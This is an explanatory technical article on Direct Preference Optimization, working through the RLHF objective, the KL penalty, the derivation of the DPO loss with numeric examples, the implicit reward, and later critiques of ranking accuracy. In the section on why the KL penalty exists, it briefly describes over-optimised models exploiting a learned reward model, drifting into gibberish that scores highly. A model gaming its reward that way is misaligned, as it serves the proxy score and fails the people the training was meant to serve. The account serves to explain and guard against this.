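# Preference training against a frozen reference model: how DPO works and why it is said to need two models in memory

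## Background: preference pairs, response probabilities and the KL penalty

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure that developers then used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and it measures the change against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which training started. People often say that DPO therefore needs two models in memory. The loss does need the reference model's probabilities for every response in the dataset, but this does not necessarily mean that the reference model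 has to stay loaded.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the end.

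Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and the very short response "Light scatters". Suppose it splits into three tokens: "Light", "scatters" and a marker that ends the response. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Training software uses natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log 0.5 + log 0.25 + log 0.8 = −0.69 − 1.39 − 0.22 = −2.30

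Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. The sum is the log-probability of the response. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable response. Using logarithms also avoids numbers too small for a computer to store accurately. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for a single-precision number, but its log-probability is about −139.

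Long responses thus get low log-probabilities just because they are long. A high log-probability also doesn't mean that a response is good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. When people compared two summaries from those models, the one they preferred had the higher log-probability under a supervised baseline no more than half the time.

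Scoring an existing response takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the prompt and response together and outputs next-token probabilities at every position. Generating a response is slower because each new token needs its own pass.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winning) and a rejected response y_l (l for losing). In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives an example where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

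The judgement can come from a person or from another model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Swiss open models whose developers used a judge model and no human rankings. A pool of 24 models, from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, generated the responses, and the judge model scored them. The developers took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

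Human judgements of this kind are noisy. In the summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. It makes sense, then, to treat each label as a random outcome whose odds depend on how much better one response is. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the backbone of reward modelling, does this by giving every response a numerical score r(x,y), the reward:

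p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both, or any other amount that depends only on the prompt, doesn't change the result, so no amount of pairwise data can determine the absolute level of the reward. Developers set that level by convention. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI assistant model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they shifted the rewards so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. The derivation of the DPO loss relies on being able to add a prompt-dependent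 amount to both rewards without changing the result.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

InstructGPT also supplied the standard form of the older pipeline, which has three stages.

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to give those responses a high log-probability. The result is the SFT checkpoint.

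Next, to provide data for the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then replaced the output layer of an SFT model with one that produces a single number, and trained the model to minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Minimising this loss fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. The loss falls as the reward model scores the chosen response, y_w, further above the rejected one, y_l.

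In the reinforcement learning stage, the SFT model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is not the reward alone. It is the average, over prompts and over responses sampled from the trained model, of

r(x,y) − β × (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

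where π_θ is the trained model and π_ref is the frozen SFT checkpoint. The average of the bracketed difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how much it costs. If "Light scatters" had a log-probability of −2.30 under the reference model and now has −1.61 under the trained model, it has become twice as likely, and it contributes 0.69. Responses that have become less likely contribute negative amounts, but the average is never below zero, and it equals zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

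A case with just two possible responses shows what β does. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of one half, response A has reward 1 and response B has reward 0. Moving to 90% A and 10% B raises the expected reward by 0.4, and the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04 and the move is well worth making. With β = 2 the penalty is 0.74 and the trained model does better to stay closer to where it began. (The order of the two models matters. Measured from the reference model's side the same shift gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one.)

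Implementations usually apply the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each token is penalized by β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the trained and reference models, while the reward model's score is given once, at the end of the response. Whether the penalty is applied per token or to the whole response, the reference model has to score text that the trained model has just produced.

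### Why the penalty was there

The reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and it is reliable only on text similar to its training data. To test what happens on less similar text, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against one reward model with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell away from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preference. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a model drifts into gibberish that earns a high reward. Staying close to the SFT checkpoint keeps the trained model's output in the region where the reward model's scores are reliable.

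The KL term also encourages varied responses. If only reward mattered, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring response to a prompt every time. The KL term penalizes this because the reference model spreads its probability over many responses.

The KL penalty is older than chat assistants. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, traces it to dialogue agents of 2017 and notes that the first application of RLHF to language models, in 2019, did not fix β. The researchers chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. Lambert also reports that the trained model has much less to exploit when the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, and that several 2026 recipes for reinforcement learning omit the penalty. Those for the Kimi K2 and K3 models use no reference model at all. This fits the original rationale, since the penalty was mainly a defence against errors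 in a learned reward.

### Four models, and what each one costs to run

PPO-style training involves at least four models, by the count in *Efficient RLHF* (2023):

| Model | Starts as | Do its weights change during PPO? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model (policy, or actor) | copy of the SFT checkpoint | yes | the responses, and their log-probabilities |
| Reference model | copy of the SFT checkpoint | no | log-probabilities for the KL penalty |
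| Reward model | the model fitted to preference pairs | no | a score for each response |
| Value model (critic) | copy of the reward model | yes | a running estimate of the reward still to come |

The reward model need not be the same size as the model being trained. Stiennon and colleagues used equal sizes for the trained, reward and value models, but InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even though the largest trained model had 175 billion.

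The four models also need different amounts of memory. The reference and reward models only run forward passes, so a GPU has to hold little more than their weights, as *HybridFlow* (2024) points out. The trained and value models also need a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient. The optimizer uses the gradient to set the direction and size of the change to each weight. These two models therefore need extra memory for the gradients and for the values the optimizer stores.

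In full fine-tuning, the optimizer updates every weight of the model. Training with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead keeps the original weights frozen and adjusts only a pair of small matrices added alongside each selected weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, less than 1% as many.

Adapters also let several models share one full set of weights. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a PPO set-up in which the GPUs held only the SFT model in full, and the trained, reward and value models were LoRA adapters and output layers on top of it. The four models therefore needed only one full set of weights in memory. In DPO too, the number of models in the formula can differ from the number of full copies in memory.

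DPO needs no separate reward model or value model, and in its original form it generates no text during training. It keeps only the trained model and the reference model. The reference model comes from the KL penalty, which was already used in RLHF on language models years before DPO appeared.

### DPO in recent training recipes

DPO is still a common stage in openly published recipes, though its place varies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, puts it between SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) also places it after SFT. *Limite 1B* (2026), from November, uses one epoch of DPO on a fixed dataset after distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output probabilities. Others use online DPO, which builds new pairs from the trained model's own responses during training. *Ministral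 3* (2026) reports significantly better alignment with human preferences from online DPO than from the offline version. Xu and colleagues ran DPO after reinforcement learning. Online DPO alone made their 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so they trained it on a fixed dataset first, and the two stages together raised its average benchmark score from 55.3% to 61.2%. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, regards DPO as a route to a solid model but not to the best one, and thinks most labs have the engineering resources to get higher peak performance by other means.

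## How the reference model enters the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective that PPO maximises in RLHF, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that objective so that it needs no reward model, only the probabilities of the trained model and the reference model.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The response with the highest reward is the one the reference model is least likely to give.

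### Finding the best policy

For a single prompt x, the task is to choose the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) × [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The sum over all possible responses is the average of the bracketed term over responses sampled from π. Keeping the reference model's probabilities gives an average reward of 0.7 with no penalty, for a total of 0.7. Always giving response 3 yields a reward of 2, but the penalty is log(1/0.2), or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The best policy must lie between these.

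To find it, divide the objective by −β. Dividing by a negative number turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the quantity to minimise is now the average of

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β

Because r/β is the same as log exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The average of log(π/q) over responses from π is the KL divergence of π from q, provided that q is a probability distribution. The denominator here is not one, because its values don't add up to 1. In the example they are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.815 and 0.2 × e² = 1.478, which add up to 2.793. This total is called the partition function:

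Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Lambert brings Z(x) into the derivation, in *Lecture 6*, just to repair this defect. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution, and subtracting log Z(x) afterwards keeps the total unchanged:

log [ π(y|x) / π\*(y|x) ] − log Z(x), where π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The average of the first term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. The second term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π\*.

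| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability, π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward, r | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| π_ref × exp(r/β) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 | 2.793 (= Z) |
| Best policy, π\* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1 |
| Log-ratio, log(π\*/π_ref) | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | |

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Response 3 becomes 2.65 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Response 2 becomes slightly less likely, even though its reward of 1 is above the average of 0.7, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.027 here. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, its probability stays zero whatever its reward. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues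 assumes that this never happens, which is safe for language models because they give every token some probability.

The value of the original objective for any policy π is β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π\*). Its maximum is β log Z(x), which is 1.027 in the example. The reference model scores 0.327 below this maximum, and the policy that always gives response 3 scores 0.637 below it, which agrees with their totals of 0.7 and 0.39 above.

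*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output while it generates text, gives a shorter derivation using calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β plus a constant that is the same for every response, and the constraint fixes that constant at −log Z(x). The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. The formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work.

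### Why Z(x) is out of reach

The formula for the best policy is simple, but it is hard to compute directly because it contains Z(x), a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different responses of 20 tokens.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so one can estimate it by generating some responses, scoring them and averaging the exponentials. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) does this with a batch of samples. But exp(r/β) grows so fast with r that a few rare, high-reward responses can dominate the average, and a small sample will probably miss them.

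Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, worked out how bad this gets. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then the estimate of β log Z(x) from n samples has a typical error of about

(β / √n) × √(exp(s²/β²) − 1)

as long as n is large compared with exp(s²/β²). With s = 1 and β = 1, a hundred samples give an error of about 0.13, which is tolerable. With β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, exp(s²/β²) is e¹⁰⁰, and a usable estimate would take more than 10⁴⁰ samples for each prompt. Real rewards aren't exactly normal, but Matrenok and colleagues point out that any distribution with a long upper tail has the same problem.

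Some methods replace Z(x) with something easier to compute. The Kimi K1.5 and K2 developers used the average reward in place of β log Z(x), and used the version of the model that generated the responses as the reference instead of a fixed model. The average reward is a good approximation when β is large. In the three-response example it is 0.7, while β log Z(x) is 0.73 for β = 10, 1.03 for β = 1 and 1.84 for β = 0.1. For small β the substitution therefore changes the solution. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that it acts like an extra penalty on large changes in probability, which helps stability when there are few samples.

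Matrenok and colleagues instead replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z(x) is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1). Because Z(x) is known, training can use single scored responses rather than pairs. The resulting loss still contains log(π_θ/π_ref), so it still requires the reference model's probabilities.

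DPO deals with Z(x) more simply, by using the data in a way that makes it cancel.

### Turning the formula round

So far the reward has been given and the policy unknown. DPO reads the formula in the other direction. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log π\*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So the reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. This gives the correct rewards for response 3, 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, and response 1, −1.027 + 1.027 = 0. Anyone who knew the best policy and the reference model could calculate the rewards up to that unknown amount for each prompt.

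The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt,

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − β log Z(x)

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and with them the only part of the formula that nobody could compute. What remains is the difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by β. Putting it into the logistic function gives the probability that a labeller prefers y_w:

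p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log(π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The log-ratios for responses 3 and 1 are 0.973 and −1.027. They differ by exactly 2, as the rewards do, and σ(2) = 0.881.

The cancellation works because the two responses share a prompt. If they answered different prompts, the term β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain in the formula. Losing β log Z(x) affects neither the preferences nor the best policy, because both stay the same when every reward for a prompt shifts by the same amount. In the example, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies Z(x) by e⁵ and leaves π\* unchanged.

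Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels when labellers rank more than two responses, under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners use this version far less.

### From the formula to a loss

The formula contains π\*, which is still unknown. DPO puts the trained model π_θ in its place and adjusts the weights until the predicted preferences fit the labels. This is maximum likelihood, the same principle that fits an ordinary reward model. The loss is the average over preference pairs of

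L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, but it replaces the reward model's score with the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model.

The example shows why minimising this loss leads to π\*. Suppose labellers compare the responses so often that their choices match the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. Response 3 then beats response 1 in 88.1% of comparisons and loses in the other 11.9%. If m is the margin of implicit rewards between the two, the average loss on this pair is

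−0.881 × log σ(m) − 0.119 × log σ(−m)

Training starts with the two models identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss is lowest at m = 2, where it is 0.365. It rises to 0.406 at m = 3, because the higher margin adds more loss on the minority of opposite labels than it removes on the rest. Similarly, the loss for responses 2 and 1 is lowest when the margin between them is 1.

These two margins determine the whole policy. Since β is 1, response 3 must be (0.2/0.5) × e² = 2.956 times as likely as response 1, and response 2 must be (0.3/0.5) × e = 1.631 times as likely. The only probabilities with these ratios that also add up to 1 are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, the values in the table. Dividing by Z(x) is unnecessary because a language model's output layer already makes the probabilities add up to 1.

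The example gives the margin that minimizes the loss with unlimited data. In real datasets most pairs have just one label, so there are no opposite labels on the same pair to limit the margin, and training can push it past that point.

### What goes wrong without the reference term

Leaving out the reference probabilities changes the predicted preference, even though they are fixed numbers. In the example, the two responses' values of log π\* are −0.637 and −1.720, and comparing these directly gives a difference of 1.084 instead of 2. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers response 3 becomes σ(1.084) = 0.747 instead of 0.881.

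Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relation in a form that explains the gap:

log π\*(y_w|x) − log π\*(y_l|x) = [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] + [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)] / β

The best policy's log-probability margin is the sum of the reference model's margin and a margin that comes from the reward. Here the reference model's margin is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916, which is negative because the reference model favours response 1. The reward adds 2, so the total is −0.916 + 2 = 1.084. Subtracting the reference model's margin leaves the margin from the reward, which is the part the labels reflect.

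Without the reference term in the loss, training would therefore move the model away from the correct policy, π\*. On comparisons of responses 3 and 1, π\* would have an average loss of 0.421, above the minimum of 0.365. A policy that fit all the comparisons would give the three responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. This would be the best policy if the reference model gave all three responses the same probability, but under the original objective it scores 0.98, compared with 1.03 for π\*.

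For a real language model, dropping the reference term from this derivation amounts to using a reference model that assigns every string of tokens, fluent or not, the same probability. The KL penalty would then no longer keep the trained model near a good checkpoint. Losses without a reference model exist, but they need a different justification.

### Four log-probabilities for each pair

To compute the loss for one preference pair, the training program needs the log-probability of each response under both the trained model and the reference model. The table lists these four log-probabilities, with their values in the example when response 3 is chosen, response 1 is rejected and the trained model has reached π\*.

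| | Chosen response, y_w | Rejected response, y_l | Carries a gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, π_θ | −0.637 | −1.720 | yes |
| Reference model, π_ref | −1.609 | −0.693 | no |

Only the response's tokens count towards each entry, and the prompt serves as context. In pseudocode, the loss is:

```
# trained model
pol_w = response_logprob(policy, x, y_w)          # gradient
pol_l = response_logprob(policy, x, y_l)          # gradient

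# reference model
with no_gradients():
    ref_w = response_logprob(reference, x, y_w)   # constant
    ref_l = response_logprob(reference, x, y_l)   # constant

pol_margin = pol_w - pol_l                        # gradient
ref_margin = ref_w - ref_l                        # constant
loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * (pol_margin - ref_margin))   # gradient

# for monitoring only
reward_w = beta * detach(pol_w - ref_w)           # no gradient
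reward_l = beta * detach(pol_l - ref_l)           # no gradient
```

The code groups the four numbers by model, while the formula groups them by response. Both give the same result because (a − b) − (c − d) equals (a − c) − (b − d). In the example, the result is 1.084 − (−0.916) = 2.

Training changes only the trained model's weights, which the gradient reaches through pol_w and pol_l. The reference model's outputs affect the size of the update, but no gradient flows back into that model. The last two lines compute the implicit rewards so that developers can monitor training. The code published by Rafailov and colleagues detaches these rewards, which excludes them from the gradient calculation.

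The loss function takes numbers as inputs and contains no language model. For example, PyTorch documents a related preference loss, RSO, whose four inputs are the trained and reference models' log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The reference log-probabilities can come from a loaded model or a file without changing how the function works. If the user does not supply a reference model, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a standard implementation, uses the model as it was before DPO training began.

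### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that real language models can't do this. A network has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. There may be no setting of the weights that produces the ideal policy π\*. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in that case DPO finds the closest fit to the preference probabilities, and that what counts as closest depends on how often each comparison appears in the dataset.

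They construct a case where this does harm. Three responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^−θ for B and 1 for C, so raising A's probability lowers B's. If nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between A and C, DPO raises θ because A is better than C. This makes B, the best response, less likely. With β = 10 and only comparisons between A and C, θ ends up at 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would have lowered θ instead.

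A policy with one adjustable number is an extreme case, and a model with billions of weights can separate responses much better. But the problem doesn't seem to be limited to toy examples. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a modified loss with extra variables that compensate for the missing flexibility, and on real language models it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

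Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability or when β is large. In the three-response example, it fails for any β above about 2.18. With β = 3, the best policy is (0.382, 0.320, 0.298), so the worst response is still the most likely.

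This seems too strong as a condition for equivalence. The algebra also holds for β = 3: the log-ratios of responses 3 and 1 differ by 0.667, three times that is 2, and the preference probability is again 0.881. With Bradley–Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, DPO and RLHF still share the same optimum, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's own optimum can favour the rejected response. Their argument does show that a trained model can predict the labels well, relative to its reference model, and still be more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one. A low DPO loss is evidence that the trained model has improved on the reference model, but how good it is depends on how good the reference model was.

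### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. One task came close to testing the derivation directly. The models had to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Because both the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model could be measured, the researchers could plot how much reward each method achieved at a given divergence.

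The DPO paper reports 22 training runs across several methods and settings, including four values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, with the models evaluated every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one. Because both methods have the same objective, this suggests that DPO optimised it more effectively in this setting, whatever the limits of the closed-form argument.

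The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset and human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. All methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time at PPO's best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not in the preference training data, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

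A 4-point lead from an automated judge is modest, but the human comparison favored the same method. With the prompt that asked for concise summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

The third task was single-turn dialogue, with about 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. No suitable SFT checkpoint existed, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the chosen responses alone and used the result as the reference model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose output GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses. The comparison with PPO was weaker on this task because the researchers found no prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the base model. They used the best of 128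 sampled responses as a rough substitute for PPO.

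## The implicit reward: what the log-ratio measures

For a prompt x and a response y, Rafailov and colleagues define the implicit reward in the DPO loss as

r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = β × (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

The log-ratio measures how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the reference model. The log-ratio of 0.69 for "Light scatters" gives an implicit reward of 0.069 when β is 0.1. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. During training, the implicit rewards can't all become positive, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 and some must fall if others rise.

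The implicit reward measures how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the reference model, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable. A stock phrase that both models produce equally often has an implicit reward of zero, while a rare response that has become ten times more likely has a positive one. A trained reward model also scores responses, but without a reference model. Both scores are estimates of the true reward, learned from the same kind of labels. The true reward is the score that generates the labellers' choices, according to the Bradley–Terry model, and nobody can observe it outside artificial experiments.

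### Rewards that differ only by prompt

In the three-response example, where β is 1, the best policy's implicit rewards are all lower than the true rewards by β log Z(x), or 1.027. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Such a shift changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so preference data can at most identify a class of equivalent reward functions.

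Their theorem is that every such class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response some probability. To prove it, take any reward r in the class and subtract β log Z(x). The result is still in the class, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and by the rearranged formula from the derivation it equals β log(π_r/π_ref), where π_r is the best policy for r. The subtraction picks out the member for which

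Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1

With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this sum is 2.793. With the implicit rewards, it is 0.179 + 0.292 + 0.529 = 1. No other member of the class gives a sum of 1, because adding an amount c to every reward multiplies the sum by exp(c/β).

So DPO loses no generality in principle by writing the reward as a log-ratio, although a real network may be unable to represent the policy the theorem requires. Conversely, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a model is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, as long as it never produces a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. This is also true of a model trained on random labels, so it isn't evidence that the reward is good. The reward's quality depends on the labels and on how well training generalises from them.

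### Within a prompt and across prompts

*Reward Auditor* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, notes that one can ignore Z(x) when comparing responses to the same prompt. Ignoring it when comparing responses to different prompts can reverse their order. Suppose a second prompt also has three possible responses, each with a true reward of 5. Because the rewards are equal, the best policy matches the reference model on this prompt, and all three implicit rewards are zero. The best response to the first prompt has a true reward of only 2 but an implicit reward of 0.973, so sorting all the responses by implicit reward would put it above the three better ones.

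The difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt can be compared across prompts. If the fit is exact, a difference of 2 means that labellers prefer the response with the higher reward 88.1% of the time. A developer could therefore use these differences to find the prompts with the clearest preferences, but could not use implicit rewards to find the prompts with the best answers.

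An ordinary reward model has part of this problem too, because pairwise labels don't determine its level for each prompt either. But its level depends on how the network generalises, while the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes the level of the implicit reward.

### When the reward and the probability disagree

Implicit rewards in the right order don't guarantee probabilities in the right order. Take β = 0.1 and these log-probabilities:

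| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Trained model | −18 | −16 | −2 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Training has worked as intended. The implicit rewards are in the right order, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554. But the rejected response is still 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one, down from 148 times under the reference model. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of policies whose log-probability margin is above the reference model's but below zero.

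To find out how common this is, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguished two measures in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Ranking accuracy is the share in which it has the higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from the ratio of two models.

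They sampled 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets and tested open models that had been through DPO or RLHF, including Zephyr 7B, Tulu 2 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B. Most had a ranking accuracy below 60%. They then calculated what each model would have achieved at the exact optimum of its training objective, where

π\*(y_w|x) / π\*(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

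and α is the share of raters who prefer y_w. For the pair in the table, the reference ratio is e⁻⁵ and the exponent is 10, so the optimum puts the chosen response first if more than 62% of raters prefer it. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, the four models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, while the optimum for a middling value of β would have ranked 93% to 99% correctly. The position of the optimum therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, and most of it arises because training stops far from that optimum. For DPO, Chen and colleagues blame the objective itself, which they find poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

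Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because margins grew on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. When the validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly.

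Some pairs need an extremely low loss before the trained model ranks them correctly. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher than the chosen response's by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). In the table, c is 5 and the threshold is 0.474, which training can reach. But if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer, with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the extra length alone could make c 50, which lowers the threshold to 0.0067.

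Length also makes the headline figures look worse than they are. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability, and this probably explains why the AlpacaFarm results can fall below the 50% expected from guessing. After dividing by length, the same models score 53% to 54%, which is still poor. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, it rose together with the win rate (the share of the model's responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to a baseline's) only while the model's weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. A model is also very unlikely to generate either of two particular long responses word for word, so the order in which it ranks them is weak evidence of what it will write instead.

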